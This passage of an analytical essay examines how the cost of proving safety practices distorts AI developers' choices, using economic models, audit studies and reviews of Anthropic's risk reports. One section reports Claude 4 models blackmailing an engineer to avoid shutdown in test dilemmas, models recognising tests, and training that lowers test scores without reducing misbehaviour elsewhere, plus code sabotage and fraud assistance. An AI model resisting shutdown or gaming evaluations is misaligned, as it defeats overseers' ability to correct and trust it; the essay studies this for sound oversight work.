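| Harm prevented (*r*) | 2 | 12 |
| Implementation cost (*c*) | 1 | 4 |
| Evidence cost (*d*) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Credit if proved (*R*) | 3 | 6 |
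| **Developer's payoff with evidence** | **2** | **−1** |
| **Developer's payoff without evidence** | **−0.5** | **−1** |
| Value to society with evidence | 0.5 | 2 |
| Value to society without evidence | 1 | 8 |

With evidence, A pays the developer 0.5 + 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 2, and B pays 3 + 6 − 4 − 6 = −1. Skipping the evidence does not rescue B, because its evidence costs exactly as much as it earns. The developer therefore adopts A and drops B. Society gains $0.5 million from A and misses the $8 million that B would have been worth without evidence. (The value to society leaves out *R*, on the assumption that the developer's credit comes at the expense of customers or competitors.)

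The developer would adopt B with evidence if the cost of that evidence, *d*, fell below $5 million, because B then returns 5 − *d*. It would also adopt B without evidence if its share of the harm, *w*, exceeded one third, because 12*w* − 4 would then be positive.

The $8 million figure depends on B working, which nobody can be sure of without testing it. If there were a 50 per cent chance that B did nothing, its expected value without evidence would be $2 million. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of evidence, such as helping competitors decide which practices to copy. It therefore probably overstates what society loses when a developer chooses practices it can prove effective.

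### When one practice displaces another

Practice A does not displace practice B in this example, because the developer would drop B even if A did not exist. One practice can displace another only if the two compete for something scarce, such as the time of a few specialists.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Teachers who are paid for their students' test scores may spend more time on the skills in the test and less on curiosity or writing. A homeowner who pays a builder a bonus for finishing on time may get careless work. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured part of the job is essential, and both parts draw on the same limited attention, the best contract of the type they studied pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

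The same can happen with A and B. Suppose that *w* is 0.4 and that the developer's engineers have time for only one practice. B would now earn the developer $0.8 million without evidence, so the developer would adopt it if A were not available. But A would earn the developer $2.3 million with evidence, so the engineers work on A. If outsiders gave no credit for A, A would lose the developer $0.2 million and the engineers would build B instead. Outsiders therefore make society $7.5 million worse off by rewarding the practice that is easy to document.

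This argument for withholding credit works only if the developer would do something useful without the credit. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people put in some effort even for a fixed wage. At *w* = 0.25, the developer would not build B under any of these conditions, so if the credit for A were removed, it would build neither.

How much the tasks compete also matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula makes the best bonus for a measured task proportional to

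*v*<sub>1</sub> − *k* × *v*<sub>2</sub>

where *v*<sub>1</sub> is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *v*<sub>2</sub> the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and *k* the number of hours that each extra measured hour takes away from unmeasured work. If those values are $200 and $500 and *k* is 0.5, the result is −$50, so the employer should offer no bonus. But *k* is negative when one task makes the other easier. Engineers who attack their own filter to produce evidence also learn how to improve it, so rewarding that kind of evidence can increase work that nobody measures.

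An employer can also reduce the conflict by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could hire separate compliance staff so that new reporting duties would not take up its safety engineers' time. Dividing the work is harder for technical evidence, because the people who can test a filter properly are often the people who can build one.

Some economic models of AI regulation cannot represent this kind of displacement. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reduces safety to a single number that companies can raise by investing, and Tsoy measures safety by the amount of data used for safety training. Such models can predict that a company will invest too little in safety, but not that it will invest in the wrong practice.

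### When silence is an acceptable choice

The credit a developer gets for evidence also depends on what outsiders think of developers that provide none. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reports that economists have long argued that buyers treat withheld information as bad news. A seller with a fairly good product therefore reveals its quality so that buyers don't assume it is worse. The remaining silent sellers then look worse, so more of them disclose, until nearly all have.

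In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a cost of disclosure can stop this process. Suppose customers would pay between $0 and $20 million extra for a developer's safety if they knew how good it was, with every value equally likely, and proving it costs $5 million. In equilibrium, developers whose safety is worth less than $10 million stay silent. Customers know this, so they pay each silent developer $5 million extra, the average value for that group. A developer whose safety is worth exactly $10 million does equally well by proving it, because $10 million minus the cost of proof is also $5 million.

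The threshold in this example is twice the cost of proof. If the cost falls to $2 million, only developers worth less than $4 million stay silent, and customers pay them $2 million. If the cost rises to $10 million or more, nobody provides evidence. Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure* that Verrecchia also found a lower threshold when the information is more precise, because hiding precise information hurts a company more.

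A high threshold can discourage improvements. For example, a developer worth $4 million might be able to raise its worth to $9 million by improving safety. If proof costs $5 million, it would get no credit for the improvement, because it would stay silent before and after. If proof costs $2 million, it would gain $5 million from the same improvement. This reasoning goes beyond Verrecchia's 1983 model, which takes the company's quality as given. Einhorn and Ziv (2007) argue in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities* that companies can measure some activities more precisely than others, and that this links what they disclose to how they operate.

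Part of the cost of disclosure for AI developers is what competitors could learn from it. Anthropic gave this reason when it redacted METR's evidence about how AI was speeding up its research. Verrecchia considers this kind of cost the most compelling explanation for withholding information. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides, that the cost may shrink as the information ages. A company might therefore publish later, so a developer that is slow to release test results isn't necessarily hiding bad ones.

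Outsiders may also not know whether the developer has results to hide, which Verrecchia lists as another reason silence can persist. A developer could exploit this uncertainty by not running a test whose result it might regret. Outsiders therefore learn more if they know which tests it ran as well as which results it published.

### Checking only some claims

So far, the developer has had to prove every claim before earning credit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when a claim is worth paying to check. In his model, one person knows how a project turned out and another can find out only through a costly audit. Payments cannot depend on information that nobody checks, because the informed person would report whatever let them pay least. The best simple contract therefore fixes a payment and requires an audit only when the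 project does badly. Debt works this way, since a lender mostly examines a company's accounts when the company cannot pay.

AI regulators could similarly rely on a developer's word until something goes wrong and then investigate. This saves money, but developers have less reason to come forward. In Townsend's examples, a company that cannot repay a loan or a customer who files an insurance claim asks for the check because it brings some relief, whereas a developer that reports an incident usually makes its own situation worse. Waiting for something to go wrong is also a poor way to handle risks when a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

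Townsend then showed that random checks can work better than fixed rules, because the threat of an audit deters false claims even when most people are never audited. In the example, suppose the developer can claim credit for B without proof, but an auditor checks one claim in four. The developer pays the $6 million for evidence only if it is audited, so the expected cost is $1.5 million. The net benefit of B is now 3 + 6 − 4 − 1.5 = $3.5 million, and the developer adopts it.

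Random audits deter false claims only if the fines are large. Pretending to have B saves the developer $1 million, which is B's implementation cost minus the harm the developer would bear itself. If auditors check one claim in four, the fine has to exceed $4 million to deter this. A developer that could not build B at all would earn nothing without the false claim, so deterring it takes a fine of more than $18 million.

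Illinois will fine frontier developers at most $1 million for a first violation. With a fine that small and no damage to its reputation, the developer in the example would never adopt B honestly. Unless the auditor checks every claim, pretending to adopt B is more profitable than adopting it, but checking every claim makes B lose money again. A fine of $3 million would be enough to deter pretending if the auditor checked more than a third of claims. These results assume, as Townsend does, that an audit always finds the truth.

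### Why evidence sometimes has to be expensive

Making safety evidence cheaper can erase its value if careless developers can then produce it too, as with automated compliance paperwork. The argument comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how education can reveal ability even if students learn nothing useful.

Spence imagines two groups of workers. Workers in the first group produce 1 unit of value, and *y* years of education cost them *y*. Workers in the second produce 2 units, and the same education costs them only *y*/2 because they find studying easier. Employers cannot tell the groups apart, so they pay 2 to anyone with at least *y** years of education and 1 to everyone else. If *y** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worthwhile to study that long, so employers end up paying each worker what that worker produces. If education cost both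 groups the same, they would make the same choice, and employers could not use education to tell them apart.

Evidence about AI safety can work the same way. Suppose convincing evidence of safety earns a developer $6 million in credit, and producing it costs a safe developer $4 million and an unsafe one $9 million. Only the safe developer will produce it. If a new tool lowers both costs to $1 million, both developers will produce it, and a customer can no longer tell them apart. The customer will then give both of them less credit, even though one is safe.

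A government that subsidizes every developer's testing faces the same problem. A $2 million subsidy leaves the unsafe developer with a cost of $7 million, which is still more than the credit. A $4 million subsidy lowers that cost to $5 million, so the unsafe developer produces the evidence too. Either subsidy saves the safe developer money, but under the larger one its evidence no longer distinguishes it from the unsafe developer.

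In Spence's model, people cannot change their type, whereas a developer can decide whether to carry out a practice or only pretend to. Let *f* be the cost of producing convincing evidence for a practice that the developer has not carried out. Pretending pays *R* − *f*. Doing the work and proving it pays more only if

*f* − *d* > *c* − *wr*

Faking the evidence must therefore cost more than producing it honestly, and the difference must exceed the practice's net cost to the developer. For B, that means more than $1 million. If AI lowers *d* from $6 million to $2 million but also lets a developer fake the evidence for $2 million, nobody has a reason to build B, even though its evidence has become much cheaper.

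This condition also makes practice A look worse. If writing up an escalation procedure costs $0.5 million whether or not staff follow it, the developer earns $2 million if they follow it and $2.5 million if they don't. Society would then lose $0.5 million instead of gaining $0.5 million. Practices that are cheap to document can be the easiest to fake, so the distortion may be larger than in the original example.

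Spence's argument is a serious objection to making all evidence cheaper, but it does not justify high costs in themselves. A requirement for 500 pages of documentation might cost careful and careless developers about the same, so outsiders would learn little about how careful a developer is from seeing it comply. A test on questions the developer has never seen costs a careful developer little, while a careless developer would have to fix its filter to pass. Computer-checked proofs of ordinary software are even harder to fake.

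Developers can weaken this protection if they design the tests themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that companies may want to make evaluations less rigorous than they should be so that their systems are less likely to fail them. It adds that a company may also have good reasons to design its own evaluations, such as fitting them to the way it already works.

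Signalling can also waste money when it works. In Spence's example, if half the workers are more productive than the other half and no one studies, employers pay everyone the average of 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones get less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so everyone is worse off. The cost of safety evidence is easier to justify, since regulators and customers can use the evidence to avoid dangerous products.

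Expert buyers need less safety evidence from developers. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, extended Spence's signaling model to employers who can partly judge workers themselves, and found that some able workers then skip the costly signal and go to the better-informed employers. Similarly, a bank with its own AI testers might buy from a developer that has good safeguards but little paperwork to document them.

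### What liability, audits and subsidies change

The table compares several ways to make B worthwhile for the developer. It assumes that the developer does not fake evidence, and it again uses *w* = 0.25 except where liability changes.

| Change | When the developer adopts B | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| More liability | *w* above one third, without evidence | $8 million |
| Random audits | fewer than 5 in 6 claims checked | $6.5 million if 1 in 4 |
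| Cheaper tests | *d* below $5 million | $5 million if *d* is $3 million |
| Subsidised tests | subsidy above $1 million | $2 million |
| More credit for proof | *R* above $7 million | $2 million |

Liability works best here because it rewards reducing harm, whether or not anyone has documented the reduction in advance. But a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If B's benefit comes from removing a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $12 billion disaster, a developer with $3 billion in assets would bear at most a quarter of the damage, however strict the law. The developer would need more than $4 billion in assets for liability alone to be enough.

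Subsidies and cheaper tests look the same to the developer, but only cheaper tests lower the total cost to society. If a government pays $2 million of the $6 million, the testing still costs $6 million in total, whereas shared tests or better software reduce the work needed. The subsidy is still worthwhile in this example, since society ends up $2 million better off than without B.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow. They argue that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while checking that work depends on scarce human time. This makes it profitable for companies to deploy unverified systems while other people bear much of the risk. They want governments to treat verification tools and reliable reference data as public goods, and to make companies liable for rare but severe harm. They also warn against using AI to check AI,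 because both may have the same blind spots. Formal verification is a partial exception to their pessimism about checking costs.

Audits can also help by making evidence harder to fake. An auditor who chooses some of the tests, or interviews the staff who are supposed to follow a procedure, raises the cost of faking evidence (*f*) more than the cost of producing it honestly (*d*). An audit that repeats a developer's paperwork raises *d* but has little effect on *f*.

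A regulator could also require B. Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels increase investment in safety but reduce profits, and that strict minimums could slow adoption or drive the model provider out of the market. In this example, requiring B with full evidence would cost the developer $1 million, which a profitable company could easily afford. But the regulator would have to know that B was the right practice.

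### What to look for

If evidence costs distort developers' choices, more developers should adopt a practice when it becomes easier to prove that it works, even if it works no better than before and costs no less to carry out. For instance, a new standard test for filters should lead some developers to adopt better filters. Rogers's finding that patents rose after the FDA lowered its evidence requirements for some devices fits this pattern, though it concerns new products rather than safety practices.

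Developers can also be expected to behave differently where nobody gives them credit. If they protect internal models with safeguards they don't document, they must value the safeguards themselves. If they describe a procedure in published documents but staff rarely use it on internal systems, they probably adopted it mainly for the credit.

If a new reporting duty displaced other work, engineers would spend fewer hours on work that the reports do not cover, and the drop would be largest where specialists are scarce. If a developer hired more people and both kinds of work grew, the duty would have cost money without displacing anything.

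Developers might also make their safeguards only slightly better than the level that earns credit. Proving a tenfold lower failure rate takes ten times as many trials, so a developer whose customers accept a weaker claim has little reason to pay for a stronger one. It may stop improving its filter as well.

Some kinds of evidence should be more popular than their price suggests. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that testing a model's abilities often involves making it better at the task, which can teach a company how to improve its models in general. Developers that recover part of the cost this way should be more willing to test for dangerous abilities than to measure how often a safeguard fails.

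Several findings would count against the claim that evidence costs distort which practices developers choose. Developers might already spend heavily on practices they never prove to anyone, which would suggest that their own share of the harm is a strong enough incentive. The cost of proving a practice might fall sharply without changing who uses it. Or developers that bear little of the harm might choose the same practices as developers that bear most of it.

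Even if developers prefer well-documented practices, the cost of evidence may not be the reason. A practice may be hard to prove effective because it does not work. Practices that are expensive to prove may also be expensive to implement, so developers might avoid them even if proof were free. To separate these explanations, researchers need an independent measure of how much harm each practice prevents, ideally from tests that the developer did not pay for.

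Published documents are also a biased sample of developers' safety practices. Any count based on safety frameworks and model reports will mostly include practices that developers chose to document, even if they do a great deal of undocumented work. A fair test would need internal budgets and staff records from before and after a change in the cost of evidence.

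## Whether documented practices displace effective ones

No AI developer has published the budgets and staff records that would show whether documentation diverts resources from better safeguards. In other industries, researchers have measured how pollution and injuries changed when audits, inspections or certification changed. Most of their results count against the claim that demanding evidence makes companies less safe. The results do support the narrower claim that companies will buy cheap, insubstantial evidence if nobody checks it.

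### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest with the old one.

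Under the old system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at a sample of these plants without warning and found that 29 per cent of audits had falsely reported readings as within the legal limit.

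The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

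Under the old system, a plant could buy a clean report for less than the cost of an honest measurement, so it had little reason to spend money on pollution control. In that sense, documents displaced an effective practice. But the remedy was more expensive evidence, which suggests that the expense itself was not the problem.

Better pay alone probably does not explain the change, because honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work, and the average fee rose by only 21,000. The threat of a repeat visit probably mattered too, but Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package and cannot say how much each part contributed.

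Frontier AI audits lack most of these protections. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, and no outside body repeats a sample of their tests. Gyges points out that an accountant who lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest, and argues that METR would probably fail that standard. Repeating a fifth of the work in a $1 million audit would add roughly $200,000, a small amount compared with the developer's own costs.

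### Inspections and certificates

Workplace inspections give further evidence against displacement. Inspectors often go where accidents have already happened, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make inspections look harmful. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by comparing 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but had not been picked.

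Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected employers had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. The injury and compensation figures imply that the average cost of a reported injury fell by about 19 per cent, whereas it should have risen if employers had merely stopped reporting minor injuries.

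Inspectors visit the workplace and can order an employer to fix the problems they find. The study therefore shows that outside checks can improve safety, but it provides less evidence about requirements that a company can meet by submitting documents.

ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management systems, is closer to a documentation requirement. A company writes down its procedures, and an outside auditor certifies that it follows them. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, using a sample of nearly 1,000. Certified companies were more likely to survive, and those that did grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

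If paperwork had seriously crowded out safety work at these companies, injuries should have risen. But companies chose whether to seek certification, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek it. ISO 9001 also concerns the quality of products and services, so it was unlikely to improve workers' safety much. The result suggests that documentation did not do great harm, but it is only weak evidence that documentation helped.

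### Safety on paper

Safety researchers who study organisations from the inside are more worried about displacement. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) separate what an organisation does in the name of safety from how well it protects people. Some of this activity, which they call "demonstrated safety", convinces outsiders that the organisation is safe. An organisation can keep doing such work for years without knowing whether it prevents accidents, because the work also reassures managers, customers and regulators. Rae and Provan's paper is theoretical, and they do not measure how many hours this work takes away from other activities.

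In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed since engineers modified the aircraft decades earlier. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that the military's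 system of safety cases had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

A single accident cannot show how often this happens, and investigators rarely write about safety cases that worked. Looking for hazards is itself engineering work, so this case also differs from the usual picture of documents taking time away from engineering. Doing that work properly would have made the aircraft safer and provided good evidence. BAE Systems did it superficially, and nobody checked closely enough to notice, much as happened in Gujarat.

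### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers employers that use software to screen job applicants. These employers must have the software independently audited for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. The law requires this evidence but does not require an employer to fix software with a low ratio.

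For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. At most 5 per cent of the employers had therefore visibly published an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use software that it covers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do.

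Official checks later suggested that many employers were breaking the law without consequences. The city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The New York State Comptroller's office examined the same companies for an audit published in December 2025 and found at least 17 potential violations. The city agency had received only two complaints in two years.

None of this shows that audits displaced better work on bias, since most employers do not seem to have done the audits. Cost may have deterred some. But the fine is only $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, so an employer that expected no inspection had little reason to buy even a cheap audit. Laws on frontier AI are harder to evade in this way, because they use computing power and revenue to define who is covered.

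Publishing an audit can also be risky for an employer. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so an honest audit of a biased tool could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer with such a tool would then prefer not to publish, even if the audit were free.

### What frontier developers promise and what they show

Published safety policies show part of the pattern that displacement would produce. The table lists eight elements that METR looked for in twelve companies' policies. The last column gives examples of evidence that would help an outsider judge whether each element works.

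| Element of the policy | Policies that include it | What would help show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | Failure rates against skilled attackers |
| Accountability | 12 | Decisions that overseers changed |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Dated versions with reasons for each change |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Results of attempted break-ins |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Test results and their distance from the threshold |
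| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Records of releases that the company held back |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Records of training that the company stopped |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | All the set-ups that testers tried, with their scores |

A company can promise accountability and regular updates at little cost. Full elicitation requires some of the most expensive testing and is the least common element. This fits the claim that the cost of producing evidence affects which practices companies adopt.

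There are other explanations, though. The five policies without elicitation come from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. METR notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks do not focus solely on catastrophic risk, so measuring a model's full dangerous ability matters less for them. Protecting model weights well is also expensive, yet 11 policies include it. The table counts promises, which are weak evidence of how much a company spends on keeping them.

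The kind of evidence in the last column is much rarer than the promises. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies read competitors' publications to learn how they train models to behave well or monitor them, but that the publications seldom give enough detail to be as useful as they could be. She also says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

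METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of company risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all five of reports by Anthropic. Their criticisms therefore can't show how Anthropic compares with its competitors, which may have weaker evidence that METR has not reviewed.

The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues was about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

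The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment is about 60 pages long and makes eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Four arguments support this claim, drawing on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models' behavior.

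Four such arguments provide less evidence if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each argument is three times as likely to hold up if the model is well aligned. If the arguments are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to 1 in 82. If they share a weakness that makes them equivalent to a single argument, it falls only to 1 in 4. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic itself lists, is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had raised the same concern in March about an earlier Anthropic report.

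Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This kind of gap is likely if companies describe their practices partly to earn credit. But Anthropic let METR see the examples and removed nothing from METR's review, although it could have blocked publication.

The review also does not show that writing the report took resources from better safeguards. Even three person-years of writing would be a small part of the staff time at a company with thousands of employees. The lost time could matter more if a few alignment specialists wrote the report, but Anthropic has not said who did.

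*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the steps that hurt Anthropic commercially. If he is right, this is evidence against the strongest form of the displacement claim, that companies adopt only practices that are cheap to document. But Amodei has an interest in giving this account, and Anthropic also gains a reputation for safety from the practices it publicises.

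### Training a model to pass the test

Anthropic's research provides a clearer example of the difference between a good score and a good practice. The company had tested its models on fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out.

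They first tried the obvious approach of training the model on thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior on three such tests for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22 per cent |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15 per cent |
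| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3 per cent |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1 per cent |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1 per cent |

The last two methods did equally well on the test. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits that covered other situations. The model trained to give advice had the best overall misbehavior score in one of these audits, even though giving advice in a chat is quite different from acting alone with tools.

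Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who saw only the blackmail score could not have known this. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

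Descriptions of the training would not have been enough either. Claude created the advice examples by drafting an answer and then revising it to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behavior. When the researchers left out the revision, the misbehavior rate on the test was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Someone told only that the company had trained its model on ethical advice could not have known which version it used.

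Anthropic also trained models on documents about its principles and on stories in which AI systems behave well. None of this material resembled the test, but training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, and the improvement lasted through later training.

These results support part of the displacement claim, because a developer that earns credit only for the test score has no reason to prefer the method that works more widely. But Anthropic had no cost reason to use the worse method, which needed 28 times as much text to reach the same score. The problem was that a model could pass the narrow test without improving elsewhere, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road, though Anthropic was not trying to deceive anyone.

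Better tests cost more to produce. Reusing a known set of dilemmas is cheap, but writing new ones that differ from a model's training takes skilled people and has to be repeated once developers have trained on them. Anthropic paid for separate audits, learned that its first method was inadequate, and published the result. Its experience shows how a documented practice could displace an effective one and how a developer can avoid this.

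Better training against one kind of failure does not rule out others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. An auditor who used only the blackmail test would have missed them.

### Whether audits have come too early

If a good score can mislead this badly, outside audits that rely on such scores may be of little use. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature when the risk is that people lose control of AI systems.

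Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to pass them. As a result, companies' claims about this risk are too vague to audit, and auditing them anyway could give a company credit while revealing little about the danger.

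Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce new evidence. Like scientists, they would form hypotheses about a risk and find several ways to test each one. They would also publish as much of the evidence as possible so that readers could judge it for themselves. Publishing it would help competitors copy good practices and bring in scientists who do not profit from faster AI development. It would also make it easier to see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

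The reply is that people often learn what to measure by trying to audit something. METR's reviews of Anthropic give this some support. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants and poor framing and answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

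METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Examining the weak survey closely allowed METR to recommend a larger one with more detailed answers, as well as other measures that could give earlier warning. Anthropic prepared changes to the report during the review.

Experience outside AI is mixed. The American Common Criteria scheme eventually replaced general assurance levels with specific tests, but only after years of collecting no data on what its evaluations found.

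An audit regime can also make a poor measure harder to replace. Once a law or a customer accepts a test, developers have reason to train for it and to resist a harder one. *Teaching Claude Why* suggests this could happen quickly with alignment tests.

Cotra and the supporters of audits disagree less than this suggests, because she also wants outside groups to have a role inside AI companies. How much an audit can achieve depends on the claim it tests. Auditors can already check who has access to a model's weights or whether every answer passes through a filter, and the Illinois audits that begin in 2028 could usefully include such checks. The methods needed to show that a model has no hidden goals do not yet exist. Until they do, auditors should report the evidence and its limits without declaring that the model has passed.

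### Cost, secrecy, science and law

The cost of producing good evidence is only one possible reason a developer does not provide it. Each explanation implies a different outcome if testing became free.

Secrecy would continue even if tests were cheaper. When Anthropic redacted evidence from the October 2026 assessment of its research, METR had already gathered that evidence, and publishing it would have cost almost nothing. Cotra adds that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately with competitors, and that attempts to do so have gone badly.

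Free testing would not make up for immature science. Even with access to Anthropic's confidential data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. More data of the same kind might not help until researchers know how to interpret it.

Gaps in the science can also affect what companies promise. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A promise to stop unless there is convincing evidence is very hard to keep when nobody knows how to produce that evidence, so a company may find it easier to change the promise.

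Legal exposure could become a bigger obstacle if tests were free, because more tests could produce more damaging results. It can also lead companies to promise less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and a company that can be fined for breaking its commitments has an incentive to commit to less in the legally binding document, even if it could cheaply prove that it had done more. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework alongside its safety policy, and Calvin complains that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Amodei gives flexibility as the reason here too.

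Evidence cost better explains small samples and shallow reviews. Suppose a developer asks 20 researchers whether a model could do a colleague's job and none says yes. The true share who would say yes could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 researchers, again with no yes answers. At $500 for an hour of each researcher's time, the cost would rise from $10,000 to $150,000. A developer might reasonably hesitate to pay that, but a larger survey would not correct badly worded questions.

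How well readers can interpret METR's two most detailed investigations depends heavily on what METR had permission to publish. Cotra says that a careful reader of METR's report on the OpenAI agents can interpret the events about as well as she can, although METR did not publish its prompts or code. Readers of the Anthropic assessment cannot do the same because of its redactions. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the OpenAI investigation concerned an incident that was already public, while the Anthropic assessment dealt with research methods that competitors would like to copy.

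## Whether evidence costs favour established companies

A $1 million audit would cost 0.002 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year, roughly the revenue The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI in November 2026. It would cost 5 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 million a year. If the smaller company normally keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, the audit would use up half of that profit.

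Downstream developers face lower costs, but many of them are small companies. On the CEPS figures, a company with 50 employees and no quality management system would pay €156,000 to €231,000 in the first year to set one up and assess its high-risk product itself. If its annual sales were €5 million, that would be 3 to 5 per cent of its revenue. A competitor with sales of €500 million could pay ten times as much and still spend less than 0.5 per cent.

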